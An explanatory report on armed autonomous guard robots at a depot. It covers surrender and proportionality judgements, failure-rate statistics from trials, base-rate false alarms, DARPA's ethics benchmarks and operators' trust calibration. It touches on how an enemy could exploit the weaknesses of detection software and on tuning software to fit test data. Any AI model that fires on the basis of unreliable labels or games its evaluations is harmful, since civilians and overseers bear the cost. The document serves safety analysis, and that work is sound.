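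The argument that a robot can wait before shooting because it doesn't need to protect itself works when the robot is the only thing in danger. If a gunman is aiming at a guard, waiting puts the guard's life at risk. The argument also depends on orders that treat the robot as expendable, which a commander with only three robots may be reluctant to give. A robot that doesn't need to shoot to protect itself often doesn't need a gun, so the argument supports unarmed robots at least as well as armed ones.

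### Places with few civilians and judgements before launch

A weapon that attacks warships in an empty stretch of sea, or missiles heading for a ship, avoids most of the difficult questions about civilians because hardly any are there. The ICRC accepts this reasoning for weapons that target objects. But an area without civilians can still contain soldiers who are wounded or want to surrender. Some states presume that everyone in an area of heavy fighting is a target, but that presumption doesn't help when a robot finds a wounded man there.

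Supporters also argue that a person can judge proportionality before launch. For example, a commander might see six enemy trucks and no civilians in a field, then launch a weapon that chooses among the trucks. American policy can allow this, and the *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) describe weapons that select specific targets the commander didn't know about when activating them.

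The commander's judgement is sound only while the facts behind it hold. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a civilian enters the field in any ten-minute period, independent of the other periods. The chance that somebody has entered within two hours is then 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. Even if her judgement was good when she made it, it is much less reliable after two hours if nobody has checked the field again. The military advantage can also change. If the enemy abandons the trucks and farmers use them to flee, the weapon may attack vehicles that no longer serve any military purpose.

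According to Boulanin and colleagues, most states that address the question think a human judgement must come closer to the attack when the surroundings are less predictable. Some go further and read the duty of constant care as requiring supervision throughout the attack. Others reply that this could outlaw ordinary missiles that nobody can recall after launch. This objection has merit, but the scene has much less time to change during a missile's two-minute flight to a known target than during a drone's two-hour search.

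Surrender is harder to judge in advance than proportionality. A commander can estimate before launch how many civilians will be in a field, but she can't judge whether a man has surrendered until he acts.

### A man with a long tool

At 05:10, a patrol robot detects a man digging with a long-handled spade in the drainage ditch outside the depot's fence and labels him "possible weapon". He might be clearing the ditch before the day gets hot, or he might be burying a bomb. Just Security described American troops facing the same question in Afghanistan and Iraq when they saw men digging beside roads at night.

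Software easily confuses harmless objects with weapons, as recent school alarms show. In one case, a detector mistook a clarinet for a rifle and triggered a lockdown, according to the OECD's *AI Weapon Detector Triggers False Lockdown at Florida School* (2025). A better camera would correct the label, but the deciding fact under the card is whether the man is about to attack, and the robot can't determine that. A man can bury a bomb with a spade, and a farmer may carry a shotgun to scare crows. The robot can still gather useful evidence by filming whether the man puts anything in the hole. The operator can call to him over the loudspeaker or ring the farmer who owns the field.

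The mast gun stays locked because the man is outside the fence, but the false label can still cause harm because guards may walk out with rifles expecting an armed man. Something similar happened at a school in Baltimore County, where software mistook a bag of crisps for a gun. The district's security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it, but the principal didn't know it had been cancelled and asked the school's officer to intervene. The officer called the police, who handcuffed the student, according to Campus Security Today's *One Incident Shows How AI Still Isn’t the Perfect Solution for School Security* (2025). The depot's operator must be able to cancel a label on every guard's radio, not just on his own screen.

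### An intruder who drops his rifle

The next night, a man climbs the fence with a rifle and fires at a guard. The operator warns the man and prepares to shoot. The man then drops the rifle and bends forward with one hand inside his jacket. He may be holding a wound or reaching for a grenade.

If he is an enemy soldier, dropping the rifle doesn't by itself protect him under the law, but he is protected if he is surrendering or too badly hurt to fight. If he is a civilian, he is protected unless he is still taking part in the attack. The card simplifies the decision by requiring hostile intent in either case, but the operator still has to judge whether what the man is doing with his hand shows that intent.

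| Fact | Does it decide the case? | Could the robot know it? |
|---|---|---|
| The rifle is on the ground | No: he may have another weapon | Usually, in good light |
| Both hands are empty and raised | Nearly: it is a strong sign of surrender | Usually, if nothing blocks the camera |
| He is surrendering | **Yes** | No, though it may see signs |
| He is too badly wounded to fight | **Yes** | No, though it may see him fall |

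The robot's evidence is more useful for stopping a shot than for permitting one. If the camera detects a dropped rifle, the program can lock the gun and make the operator look again. A false detection then only delays the shot, and the self-defence override can cut the delay short if a guard is in danger. If the program instead treated the absence of a surrender signal as permission to fire, the robot could kill a wounded man who couldn't raise his arms. The program also has to check again between the operator's order and the shot, because the target may drop his rifle in that time.

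### Three choices for the planner

The planner can leave the judgement to a person. This is the best choice at the perimeter fence, where an intruder on foot usually leaves the operator time to question them or check a second camera. It requires a working radio link and an operator with enough information to disagree with the software. If jamming cuts the link, the robot's gun has to stay locked, and the guards must be able to manage without it.

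Alternatively, the planner can narrow the mission until the difficult judgement no longer arises. Depot staff could close the road for ten minutes, check that it is empty, and let the gun fire at drones above the stores while the operator watches. Limits that only replace the judgement with a stand-in, such as the time of night, are not enough.

If neither option works, the robot should be unarmed. The three patrol robots can find the man in the ditch, shine a light on him and relay the operator's voice without a weapon. But the response will be slower if he turns out to be an attacker, because a guard will then have to come and deal with him.

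## Testing a robot before relying on it

The depot's camera software mistakes a wheel brace for a weapon, but staff can only discover this by having someone carry one past the camera. They need such trials to learn how often the software's labels are wrong, in which conditions, and what the robot does when something breaks. Only then can they tell an operator how far to rely on a label.

### Conditions and faults at the fence

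An overall figure such as "97% accurate" is little help because it combines two kinds of error. The software may miss a rifle, which could get a guard killed, or mistake a spade for a weapon, which could get a farm worker killed. Evaluators should count each kind of error separately in daylight, darkness, rain and fog. The trials also have to include the depot's own terrain, such as the long grass in the ditch and the concrete stores that block the radio. They need clutter (harmless objects that look suspicious, such as umbrellas and fishing rods) and interference, from headlights shining into a lens to jamming.

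Even four kinds of light and weather, three distances, five objects, and jamming on or off make 120 combinations. Evaluators can rarely repeat each one often, so they use *design of experiments*, a statistical method for choosing combinations that reveal the effect of each factor in a limited number of trials. The Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), recommends this method in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). A reduced set can still miss a fault that appears only when two conditions occur together, such as headlights on a wet road.

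A trial of the camera alone also leaves out the operator, who made the second mistake in the truck driver's case. DOT&E wants testers to measure operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, and notes that surveys are often the only way to measure these.

Evaluators then have to break things on purpose. At the depot, with blanks in the gun, they might try these faults:

| Fault | What should happen | How to try it |
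|---|---|---|
| The radio link fails | The robot stops inside the fence and the gun stays locked | Switch off the guardroom transmitter during a patrol |
| The fixed camera can't see the road | The software returns "unknown" and the gun stays locked | Cover the lens |
| The robot's position is wrong | The robot stops and alerts the operator | Shift its reported position by fifty metres |
| The operator orders a stop | The gun stops at once, whatever the software is doing | Press the button at random moments |

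Testing each fault once, by itself, isn't enough. In *Trust or Bust*, Cools and Maathuis (2024) reviewed 45 studies and concluded that nobody can fully assure an autonomous weapon's reliability in operations, because its parts interact unpredictably and situations arise that nobody expected.

### Three thousand trials without a failure

Suppose the evaluators run *n* trials and the robot never fails. This doesn't show that its failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

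```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p ≈ 3/n          (because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3)
```

After 30 trials without a failure, a robot's true failure rate could still be about 10%. After 300, it could be 1%. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, which would take the depot's staff 150 nights at 20 trials a night. If the robot fails once, they need about 4,700 trials to support the same claim.

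The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand video frames of one man with one shovel are closer to a single trial than to 3,000, because whatever confuses the software in one frame will probably confuse it in the next. The bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the trials. If 100 of the 3,000 trials took place in fog, the staff can claim only that the rate in fog is below about 3%, not 0.1%.

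Even an error rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high. If the robots label 500 people a day on the road, they will mislabel someone every other day on average.

Simulation is the obvious way to get more trials. DOT&E calls live testing across all combat scenarios "simply not feasible" and wants to use simulation to cover more of them, provided that testers keep comparing its predictions with physical tests. Those comparisons are essential because three thousand simulated trials establish only the failure rate of a simulated robot. If the simulated fog is thinner than real fog, running more trials makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error this introduces.

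### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

A low error rate can still mean that most alarms are false if what the robot is looking for is rare. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the Pentagon, reported that in 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war, nine enemy missiles threatened areas that the American Patriot air defence system was defending, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had caught 99% of the missiles and mislabelled 0.1% of the sorties as missiles (both rates are invented), it would have raised about 41 false alarms and about nine correct ones.

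| | Number | Share labelled "missile" | "Missile" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy missiles | 9 | 99% | About 9 |
| Allied sorties | 41,000 | 0.1% | 41 |

About 41 of the 50 "missile" labels would be false, even though the software labelled about 99.9% of the aircraft correctly. For even half the "missile" labels to be correct, the software could mislabel no more than about 1 in 4,600 sorties. By the 3/n rule, showing that it meets this limit would take nearly 14,000 error-free trials with friendly aircraft.

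The calculation assumes that the software classifies each sortie once. But about 60 Patriot units were watching the sky, and the Defense Science Board estimated that the possible observations of friendly aircraft numbered in the millions, so the software could have many chances to mislabel one flight. Those chances aren't independent, though, and a wrong label doesn't always lead to a launch. Patriot crews fired on allied aircraft in two incidents, compared with the calculation's figure of 41.

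An ordinary trial would hide this problem. If evaluators showed the same software 1,000 missiles and 1,000 aircraft, it would give 990 correct "missile" labels and one false one, and they might report that 99.9% of its warnings were right. The staff therefore have to combine the two error rates from the trials with a count of what actually passes their own fence. If 500 people use the depot's road each day, one armed intruder comes each year, and the software mislabels 1% of harmless people, the operator will see about 1,800 false labels a year and at most one correct label.

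### Different surroundings, enemies and software

Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that American forces took Patriot batteries to Iraq expecting heavy missile attacks, which would have required the batteries to work largely automatically. Instead, the sky was full of allied planes. Brookings quotes the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, who argues that battlefield data will always vary more than the limited samples engineers use to build and verify autonomous systems.

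The depot could make the same mistake on a small scale. If the people playing intruders are all young soldiers who walk upright towards the same gap in the fence, the trials will not test how the robot responds to an old man with a stick or a child chasing a ball.

Sometimes trials reveal a fault and nobody acts on the results. The friend-or-foe signal meant to protect allied aircraft in Iraq performed very poorly. The Defense Science Board noted that many training exercises had already revealed the problem, and was puzzled that it had never been properly fixed. At the depot, somebody needs the authority to keep a robot out of service until engineers have fixed the faults revealed in trials.

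The 3/n bound assumes that future encounters will resemble the trials, but an adaptive enemy can make that assumption false. Someone who watches the fence for a week may discover that the software misses a rifle rolled up in a carpet, and attackers could then hide their weapons that way. The robot's low failure rate with ordinary visitors would not protect against this. Brookings suggests *red teaming*, in which people play the enemy and try to defeat the system. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it can't measure the failure rate in normal use, since the red team picks the cases most likely to fail.

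Software updates can also void the results, because 3,000 clean trials are evidence only about the version the evaluators tested. Retesting can take months. According to DOT&E, the US Army began a user test of a new Patriot software version in May 2012 and finished it in January 2013 with a second *regression test*, which checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. If a supplier sent the depot an update every month, the staff would not have time to test each one this way.

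A cheaper approach is to save the pictures from every trial and run them through each new version overnight. The staff can then compare the labels and repeat fewer live trials, keeping the old version on patrol in the meantime. Saved pictures only test the labels, not how the robot moves or what an intruder does when the robot approaches. The staff should also withhold some of the pictures from the supplier, because if its engineers have adjusted the software to fit them, the score will overstate the robot's accuracy.

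### Scoring a weapon against military values

Counting wrong labels is much easier than measuring whether a weapon complies with the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent. DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) invited researchers to develop benchmarks that rate how ethically difficult a mission is and how ready a weapon is to perform it. The programme doesn't build weapons or the algorithms that run them. In December, DARPA (2024) named seven contractors, including the defence companies Lockheed Martin, RTX and Saab, the software firm Kitware, and the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Australia.

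The contractors break down the Pentagon's five principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) into things a computer can record in a simulation, such as how close people are to the target, whether the target is on a no-strike list and whether the weapon can disengage. A government team evaluates the benchmarks, and a separate group advises on ethics, law and effects on society. Testers also use the benchmarks to score the steps behind a decision, so they need access to the software's internal workings, which the maker of a commercial weapon may refuse to give.

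DARPA set numerical targets for the benchmarks themselves. In the first year, a benchmark had to be able to measure 80% of the cases it covers. It also had to return the correct level in 68% of trials with slightly varied conditions, so it could meet that target and still be wrong in almost a third of them. Both targets rise to 95% in the second year.

DARPA acknowledges that synthetic data can't fully reproduce what real sensors record, but it aims to measure how weapons reason about ethical problems, not how well they detect objects. As with Arkin's governor, a high score wouldn't show how well the real camera works.

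*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), a DARPA-funded project with several authors from Kitware, appears to have the fullest public results. The researchers tested a simulated drone that searches for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and marks it as a target. Across 215 configurations, they varied the drone's direction of approach, how well the target was hidden, and how many civilians were nearby and how close they were. The drone was good at classifying objects and completing its missions, so it would have passed a test that counted only completed missions. But it often marked targets near civilians, even in the easier configurations, and the researchers conclude that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

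The paper's scoring method can raise a drone's score when it fails a check. Each check is worth up to 100 points, depending on its difficulty, and the drone's score for a run is the lowest score among the checks it passed. A failed check is left out of the score but lowers a separate confidence figure. In the paper's worked example, a system passes checks worth 30, 80 and 50 in its first run, so it scores 30. In the second run it fails the easiest check, and its score rises to 50. Its average is then 40, with 83% confidence. If it had passed every check in both runs, it would have averaged 30 with 100% confidence, so a commander who looked only at the score would choose the worse system.

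Arkin and colleagues, at Georgia Tech, Penn State and Lockheed Martin, propose a two-part score for each of the five principles. The number measures legal compliance. 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets the minimum set by a military lawyer, and higher numbers represent percentage improvements. An optional letter marks conduct beyond what the law requires. "A", for example, is for deliberately reducing civilian harm further. The score depends on the mission's difficulty, the weapon's design and test records, and the weapon's behavior in many simulated versions of the mission.

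Keeping the law separate has a clear advantage, because no amount of honourable conduct can compensate for an illegal attack. However, an officer choosing a weapon might not know what a 20% improvement on "lawful" means. The paper describes the method but reports no test results.

Combining several ethical scores into one number creates another difficulty. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, a UNSW paper partly funded by the Pentagon, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) scored a fictional weapon in two scenarios to see which suited it better.

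| | Protecting its own force | Proportionality | Total with weights of 0.54 and 0.46 | Total with weights of 0.07 and 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 15 | 4 | **9.94** | 4.77 |
| Scenario 2 | 8 | 10 | 8.92 | **9.86** |

The first pair of weights was based only on how much the simulated results varied, while the second also took account of an expert's expectations. This change reversed the ranking, although the weapon was the same. Weights based on variation can also produce perverse results. In an example from Akay and colleagues, casualties that stay high in every scenario should count for less because they hardly vary. Giving them less weight may help to choose between scenarios, but it is a poor way to decide whether the weapon is acceptable in any of them.

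Some contractors may also use their tests to train robots. Saab plans to make its scenarios gradually harder, and expects this to help autonomous systems learn ethical behaviour. Testers would then have to keep some scenarios out of training, as the depot's staff do with their pictures.

DARPA promised that the work would be public and that anyone could test and use the eventual tools. When he announced the contracts, the programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." There appears to be no public report yet on whether any contractor has met the programme's targets.

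### The Pentagon's shortage of testers

For now, most of the testing falls to the Pentagon's ordinary test organisations, which lack methods and people. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the USD(R&E) office that oversees testing during development, says that the tools for assessing AI are still emerging and that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many systems.

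In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office warned that the drive to field weapons faster could outpace DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). DOT&E had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of weapons on a fast-track purchasing route. Legis1, a site that follows Congress, reports that DOT&E has 173 programmes on its oversight list and a depleted workforce. In June DOT&E was still analysing how many people it needed. It has called for the Defense Department to recruit and keep more specialists in software, data and AI.

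The Government Accountability Office made 13 recommendations in December 2025 after an audit found that the Pentagon's testing policies didn't fully match good practice in product development, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). Good practice means involving testers early, testing repeatedly and collecting users' opinions throughout, all of which matter for a robot whose software keeps changing.

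DOT&E plans to save time by merging the separate tests that contractors, developers and operational testers now run, and by using data from troops who receive early versions. This could help greatly with the 3,000 trials, since a hundred robots hauling supplies will produce more trials in a month than a test range could in a year. But contractors choose the conditions for their own trials and have a product to sell. Before counting those trials, the independent testers would need to check who chose the weather, the targets and the definition of a failure, which takes specialists the office is short of.

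## Matching operators' trust to the robot's reliability

The trials at the fence give the staff the robots' error rate for each kind of label in each kind of weather, and the operator in the guardroom has to use those figures to decide how much to trust the robots. The trials don't improve safety if he relies on the robots as much in fog as in daylight, or ignores the robots after a bad week.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

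*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. Reliance is what the individual then does, such as acting on a label without checking it.

Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. An operator may trust the robot's labels but be too busy to read them, or doubt them but follow them anyway because he trusts his own observations even less. A questionnaire about how much operators trust the robots is therefore a weak guide to how much they will rely on them during a mission.

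Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do, but an operator whose trust is right on average can still be wrong most of the time. If the robot's labels are right 99% of the time by day and 60% in fog, an operator who treats them all as about 80% reliable will doubt good labels by day and accept bad ones in fog. Lee and See call this poor *resolution*, meaning that a large change in the machine's ability produces only a small change in trust. Trust should also have *specificity*, meaning that it applies to a particular function at a particular time. An operator who has watched the robots climb over rubble all week may wrongly assume that their cameras are just as good.

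People base their trust in a machine on its record, how it works, and its intended purpose. Trust based on the record alone is more fragile than trust that also draws on the other two. For example, an operator who knows that the software identifies objects mostly by outline can expect it to mistake a spade for a weapon before seeing it happen.

Too much trust in automation is harmful, and so is too little. Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who trusted a malfunctioning navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. They also describe paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

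An article from Seton Hall University's Buccino Leadership Institute argues that calibration suits static automation but not modern autonomous machines, because people's trust in such machines keeps changing with their performance. Lee and See also describe trust as changing over time, so the difference is largely one of emphasis. It still matters at the depot, where a software update can make operators' well-calibrated trust wrong overnight.

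### How sure must the operator be?

Whether an operator should act on an alarm depends on the chance that it is right and on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is right, *C_false* the cost of acting on a false alarm, and *C_miss* the cost of ignoring a true one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and ignoring the alarm has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is the better choice when it costs less:

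```
(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss
p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)
```

If wrongly shooting somebody is 20 times as bad as missing an attacker, the operator needs to be 20/21 sure, or about 95%, that the person is an attacker before shooting. At a ratio of 5 to 1 the threshold is 83%, and at 100 to 1 it is 99%. The ratio is a moral judgement, so the guard commander or her superiors should set it before the shift.

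The threshold also depends on the response. These cost ratios are invented:

| Response to "possible weapon" | Cost of a wrong response compared with a miss | Chance needed that the label is right |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the second camera | 1 to 5,000 | 0.02% |
| Send a guard to the fence | 1 to 20 | 5% |
| Fire | 20 to 1 | 95% |

The depot's road could produce about 1,800 false labels for each correct one, so the chance that any one label is right is about 0.05%. That is high enough to justify checking the second camera but far too low to justify sending a guard. To raise the chance to 95%, the operator would need further evidence that is about 36,000 times as likely with an armed attacker as with a harmless person. Seeing a man climb the fence and fire at a guard would meet that standard, but seeing him hold something long would not.

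This rule is simpler than the real decision because it leaves out any harm from a correct response, including a lawful shot that kills an attacker. The rules of engagement also still apply, so an operator may fire only when the threshold is met and the card allows the shot. An operator who is 99% sure that a man has a rifle still may not fire if the man shows no hostile intent.

### Following a lost robot through smoke

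The best-known evidence of over-reliance on robots comes from a mock fire. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room. Half of them saw it perform badly on the way. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* explains that a hidden researcher controlled the robot and in some cases steered it into the wrong room and twice round in a circle. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participants opened the meeting room door, they saw the robot pointing to an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed it instead of leaving by the marked door they had come in by.

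Only 13 of the 26 participants had seen the robot fail. All 13 followed it, but a sample that small is still consistent with about one person in five refusing. The robot was also pointing to an exit, so following it was not in itself a mistake.

The researchers tested more obvious robot failures in smaller exploratory studies, with at most 16 people. In one, an experimenter told participants before the fire that the robot had broken down, and they followed it anyway. In another, the robot pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in. Only errors during the emergency made anybody question the robot.

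The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations they considered. The participants, many of them students, may have known they were in no danger, or they may have thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment, in which case they were obeying the experimenter more than the robot.

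Even so, if people in a hurry don't apply what they saw a few minutes earlier, a Monday briefing about poor labels in fog may not affect what an operator at the depot does on Thursday night. The warning should appear on his screen when the fog comes in.

### Knowing a little about AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied a task closer to the depot operator's. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

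People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm. Those with a little background relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they know. If they are right, a one-hour introduction to AI could make a complete novice more likely to accept a wrong label.

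There are two reasons for caution. The study did not randomly assign participants' backgrounds, so people who know more about AI may also differ in other ways. High scores are also a weak measure of actual knowledge, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the AI quiz questions correctly. Most high scorers must have earned their scores through familiarity and experience.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

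| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft identified correctly in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Wrong AI advice followed, as a share of all easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Right AI advice "rejected", as a share of all easier trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is the most useful because it covers only trials in which the advice was wrong. By that measure, the cadets were less than half as likely to be misled. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may be the reason, but acknowledge they can't prove it.

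Other explanations are at least as plausible. The public group's 52% in practice is barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick to their first answer. The public also took the test in 2022, whereas the cadets took it in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The gap remains after the researchers' model adjusts for practice scores and AI background. Neither factor had a significant effect of its own, although a linear model could miss the curve that Horowitz and Kahn found.

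The way the researchers counted probably explains why both groups appear in the last row to have rejected good advice almost half the time. If about half the advice was right, cadets "rejected" nearly nine out of ten pieces of correct advice. Many must already have given the right answer and had nothing to change. The researchers caution that the figure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

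### Cadets who left the robot behind

The evidence that operators trust robots too little is weaker. Galliott and Wyatt (2020), in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, asked more than 800 Australian officer cadets in early 2019 how willing they would be to deploy in a team with robots. Only 3.3% were unwilling or somewhat unwilling if a person controlled every function. If the robot could make programmed decisions to use force within set areas, 51.7% were still at least somewhat willing.

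At full autonomy, 41.9% of navy cadets, 48.2% of army cadets and 50% of air force cadets were unwilling or somewhat unwilling. Galliott and Wyatt call this a majority, but the average weighted by the size of each service is about 47%.

The cadets' main concerns were accurate targeting, which over 86% rated as important, and safety, at 83%. The questions described how independent each robot was but apparently not how reliable. Refusing to serve beside an unproven weapon may therefore reflect well-calibrated trust rather than under-use. Galliott and Wyatt identify a real risk, though. If a lieutenant won't work with a robot that has proved reliable, the platoon will probably leave it behind regardless of doctrine.

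Some platoons at West Point left a robot behind. Segars and Rovira, writing for the Modern War Institute, describe how 357 cadets were introduced to Spot, a four-legged robot, at the start of a field exercise. About three in four had never trained with a robot. A researcher controlled Spot remotely while the cadets gave it spoken orders as if it were autonomous.

In a raid on a group of buildings, some platoons abandoned Spot and others kept it in reserve. Many sent it ahead to scout, but most cadets did not trust it enough to use it until near the end. According to one cadet, it walked through a tripwire that would otherwise have caused a casualty. In a second exercise, a long march through thick woods to attack a vehicle, cadets who were enthusiastic at first found Spot too loud and too slow. After a few bad experiences, they lost trust in it and gave up on it.

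In the second case, leaving the robot behind was probably right, because a noisy robot that can't keep up is a liability on such a march. Segars and Rovira nevertheless present the case as a failure to maintain trust. The platoons that never gave Spot an order during the raid are more likely examples of under-use. The article doesn't report how many there were or compare their results with those of the platoons that used Spot.

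*Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues) studied crews who worked with armed robotic vehicles in live-fire exercises at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. The soldiers did many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the technology, even after substantial training. Their caution may have been justified, because the equipment was at an early stage of development.

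Operators can cause deaths by rejecting a machine's correct output. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

### Remedies that change trust but not accuracy

Many remedies aim to raise trust, which helps only when operators trust the robot too little. A remedy for poorly calibrated trust should make operators rely on the robot more when it is right and less when it is wrong.

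In the West Point experiment, telling cadets that an adviser was well tested increased their reliance on it without making that reliance more accurate. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when researchers described the adviser as having had "extensive testing and training", and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues read this as a good sign, because soldiers should give more weight to a well-tested system. But the experiment set the accuracy of the advice at random, regardless of the description, so the extra changes could not have made the cadets more accurate on average. A supplier's brochure could likewise increase an operator's reliance on a robot without making it more accurate.

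Galliott and Wyatt's follow-up work on design includes a way to see how confident a robot is in the decisions behind its actions. A live confidence score could help more than a general description of the robot's reliability because it changes with each label the robot assigns. But the score has to mean what the operator thinks it means. If engineers tuned it on pictures in which half the people were armed, a score of 0.87 does not mean an 87% chance of a weapon on a road where almost nobody is armed. The screen could instead show how many earlier "possible weapon" labels at the same fence, in the same weather, turned out to be right.

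A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that explanations of an AI's output can make misplaced trust more likely if they are too simplistic or too hard to follow, especially among people with little AI background. The most effective designs made users think critically about the output and check it for themselves. At the depot, "Long object, seen for one second at 80 metres" would be a useful explanation because it gives the operator a reason to look again. Asking for his own judgement before he sees the robot's label also encourages him to check for himself.

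Researchers have also tested whether a machine can win back trust after a failure by apologising or explaining itself. The Buccino article reports that the findings are inconsistent. One proposed reason is that the effect depends on how much attention the person can spare and on when the apology comes. An apology for a false alarm may restore trust, but it doesn't make the robot's next label more accurate. The operator should trust the robot again when engineers have fixed the fault, or when he knows the conditions in which it will recur.

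**Letting users see errors.** Seeing a robot fail had little effect on people in the mock fire but a very large effect on the cadets marching through the woods. Neither group could tell how often the robot failed or in which conditions. The depot's staff know both from their trials, so they can show the operator a representative set of the software's errors, such as mislabelled wheel braces and umbrellas at dusk, along with the labels it got right.

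A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation that varied between high and low accuracy. An operator who has seen 500 correct labels in a row has little reason to check the next one. Staff can therefore mix wrong labels into practice sessions, but they should never make the software worse on a real shift. They also have to tell operators how the practice mix differs from real shifts, because someone who practises with an armed intruder in every third picture may come to expect far too many of them on duty.

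Safeguards can also make people careless. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, cite research in which drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the car in front. The depot's operator might stop watching the road because he knows the gun locks when a camera detects somebody behind the target. Christianson and colleagues recommend teaching operators about this tendency and introducing AI gradually. Their evidence that such teaching works comes mostly from road safety, so it is reasonable to try but unproven for armed robots.

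### Measuring reliance in the guardroom

Christianson and colleagues also recommend monitoring both the operator's performance and the machine's. A supervisor can test the operator with recorded pictures whose correct labels she knows. The operator labels each picture, sees the software's label, and then gives a final answer. Staff should disconnect the gun before these tests so that nobody fires it in response to a staged intruder.

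Suppose two operators each see 100 pictures labeled "possible weapon". The label is right in 80 and wrong in 20, and accepting it counts as a decision to fire.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels accepted, out of 20 | 15 | 1 |
| Right labels rejected, out of 80 | 2 | 40 |
| Total mistakes | 17 | 41 |
| Cost, if a wrongful shot is 20 times as bad as a miss | 302 | 60 |
| Typical time spent checking | 2 seconds | 25 seconds |

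Operator A makes fewer mistakes than Operator B but is much more dangerous. Operator B is safer for people on the road but misses half the real intruders, and needs to learn where the labels are reliable. The supervisor should also record how often each operator's first judgement differed from the label, to avoid the counting problem in the West Point study. A correct label counts as rejected only if the operator's final judgement differed from it.

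Checking time is harder to interpret than the two error counts. An operator who gets faster may be growing careless or more skilled, so the supervisor also has to look at his errors. Comparing his times across conditions is more informative. An operator with well-calibrated trust should spend longer checking labels in fog than in daylight. If his times are the same in both, he probably isn't distinguishing between them.

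The tests need enough wrong labels to show reliably how often an operator accepts them. An operator who accepts none out of 20 could still have a true acceptance rate of about 14%.

Questionnaires are a poor substitute for these counts. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while the others detected 18.7%. A supervisor who used that scale to choose operators might have rejected the better ones. The U.S. Army's *Research suggests Soldiers, AI are trusting one another* describes a simulated gunnery study that also collected data on crews' behaviour, communication and physiology. Physiological data such as pulse may show that an operator is worried, but not whether the worry is justified.

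### From students and cadets to combat

Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in for military personnel in their task, because they see no reason to expect the two groups to identify aircraft differently. The later West Point study is evidence against this, since the cadets followed wrong advice much less often than the public did. Cadets are not experienced operators either, and Kahn and colleagues want sergeants and officers later in their careers to take the same test.

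Making a test more realistic can reverse its result. According to Georgia Tech, people in earlier simulations without a convincing emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. When there was smoke in the hallway, everyone followed the robot. An operator who sensibly doubts the robot's labels in a quiet practice session may therefore accept them when somebody is shooting.

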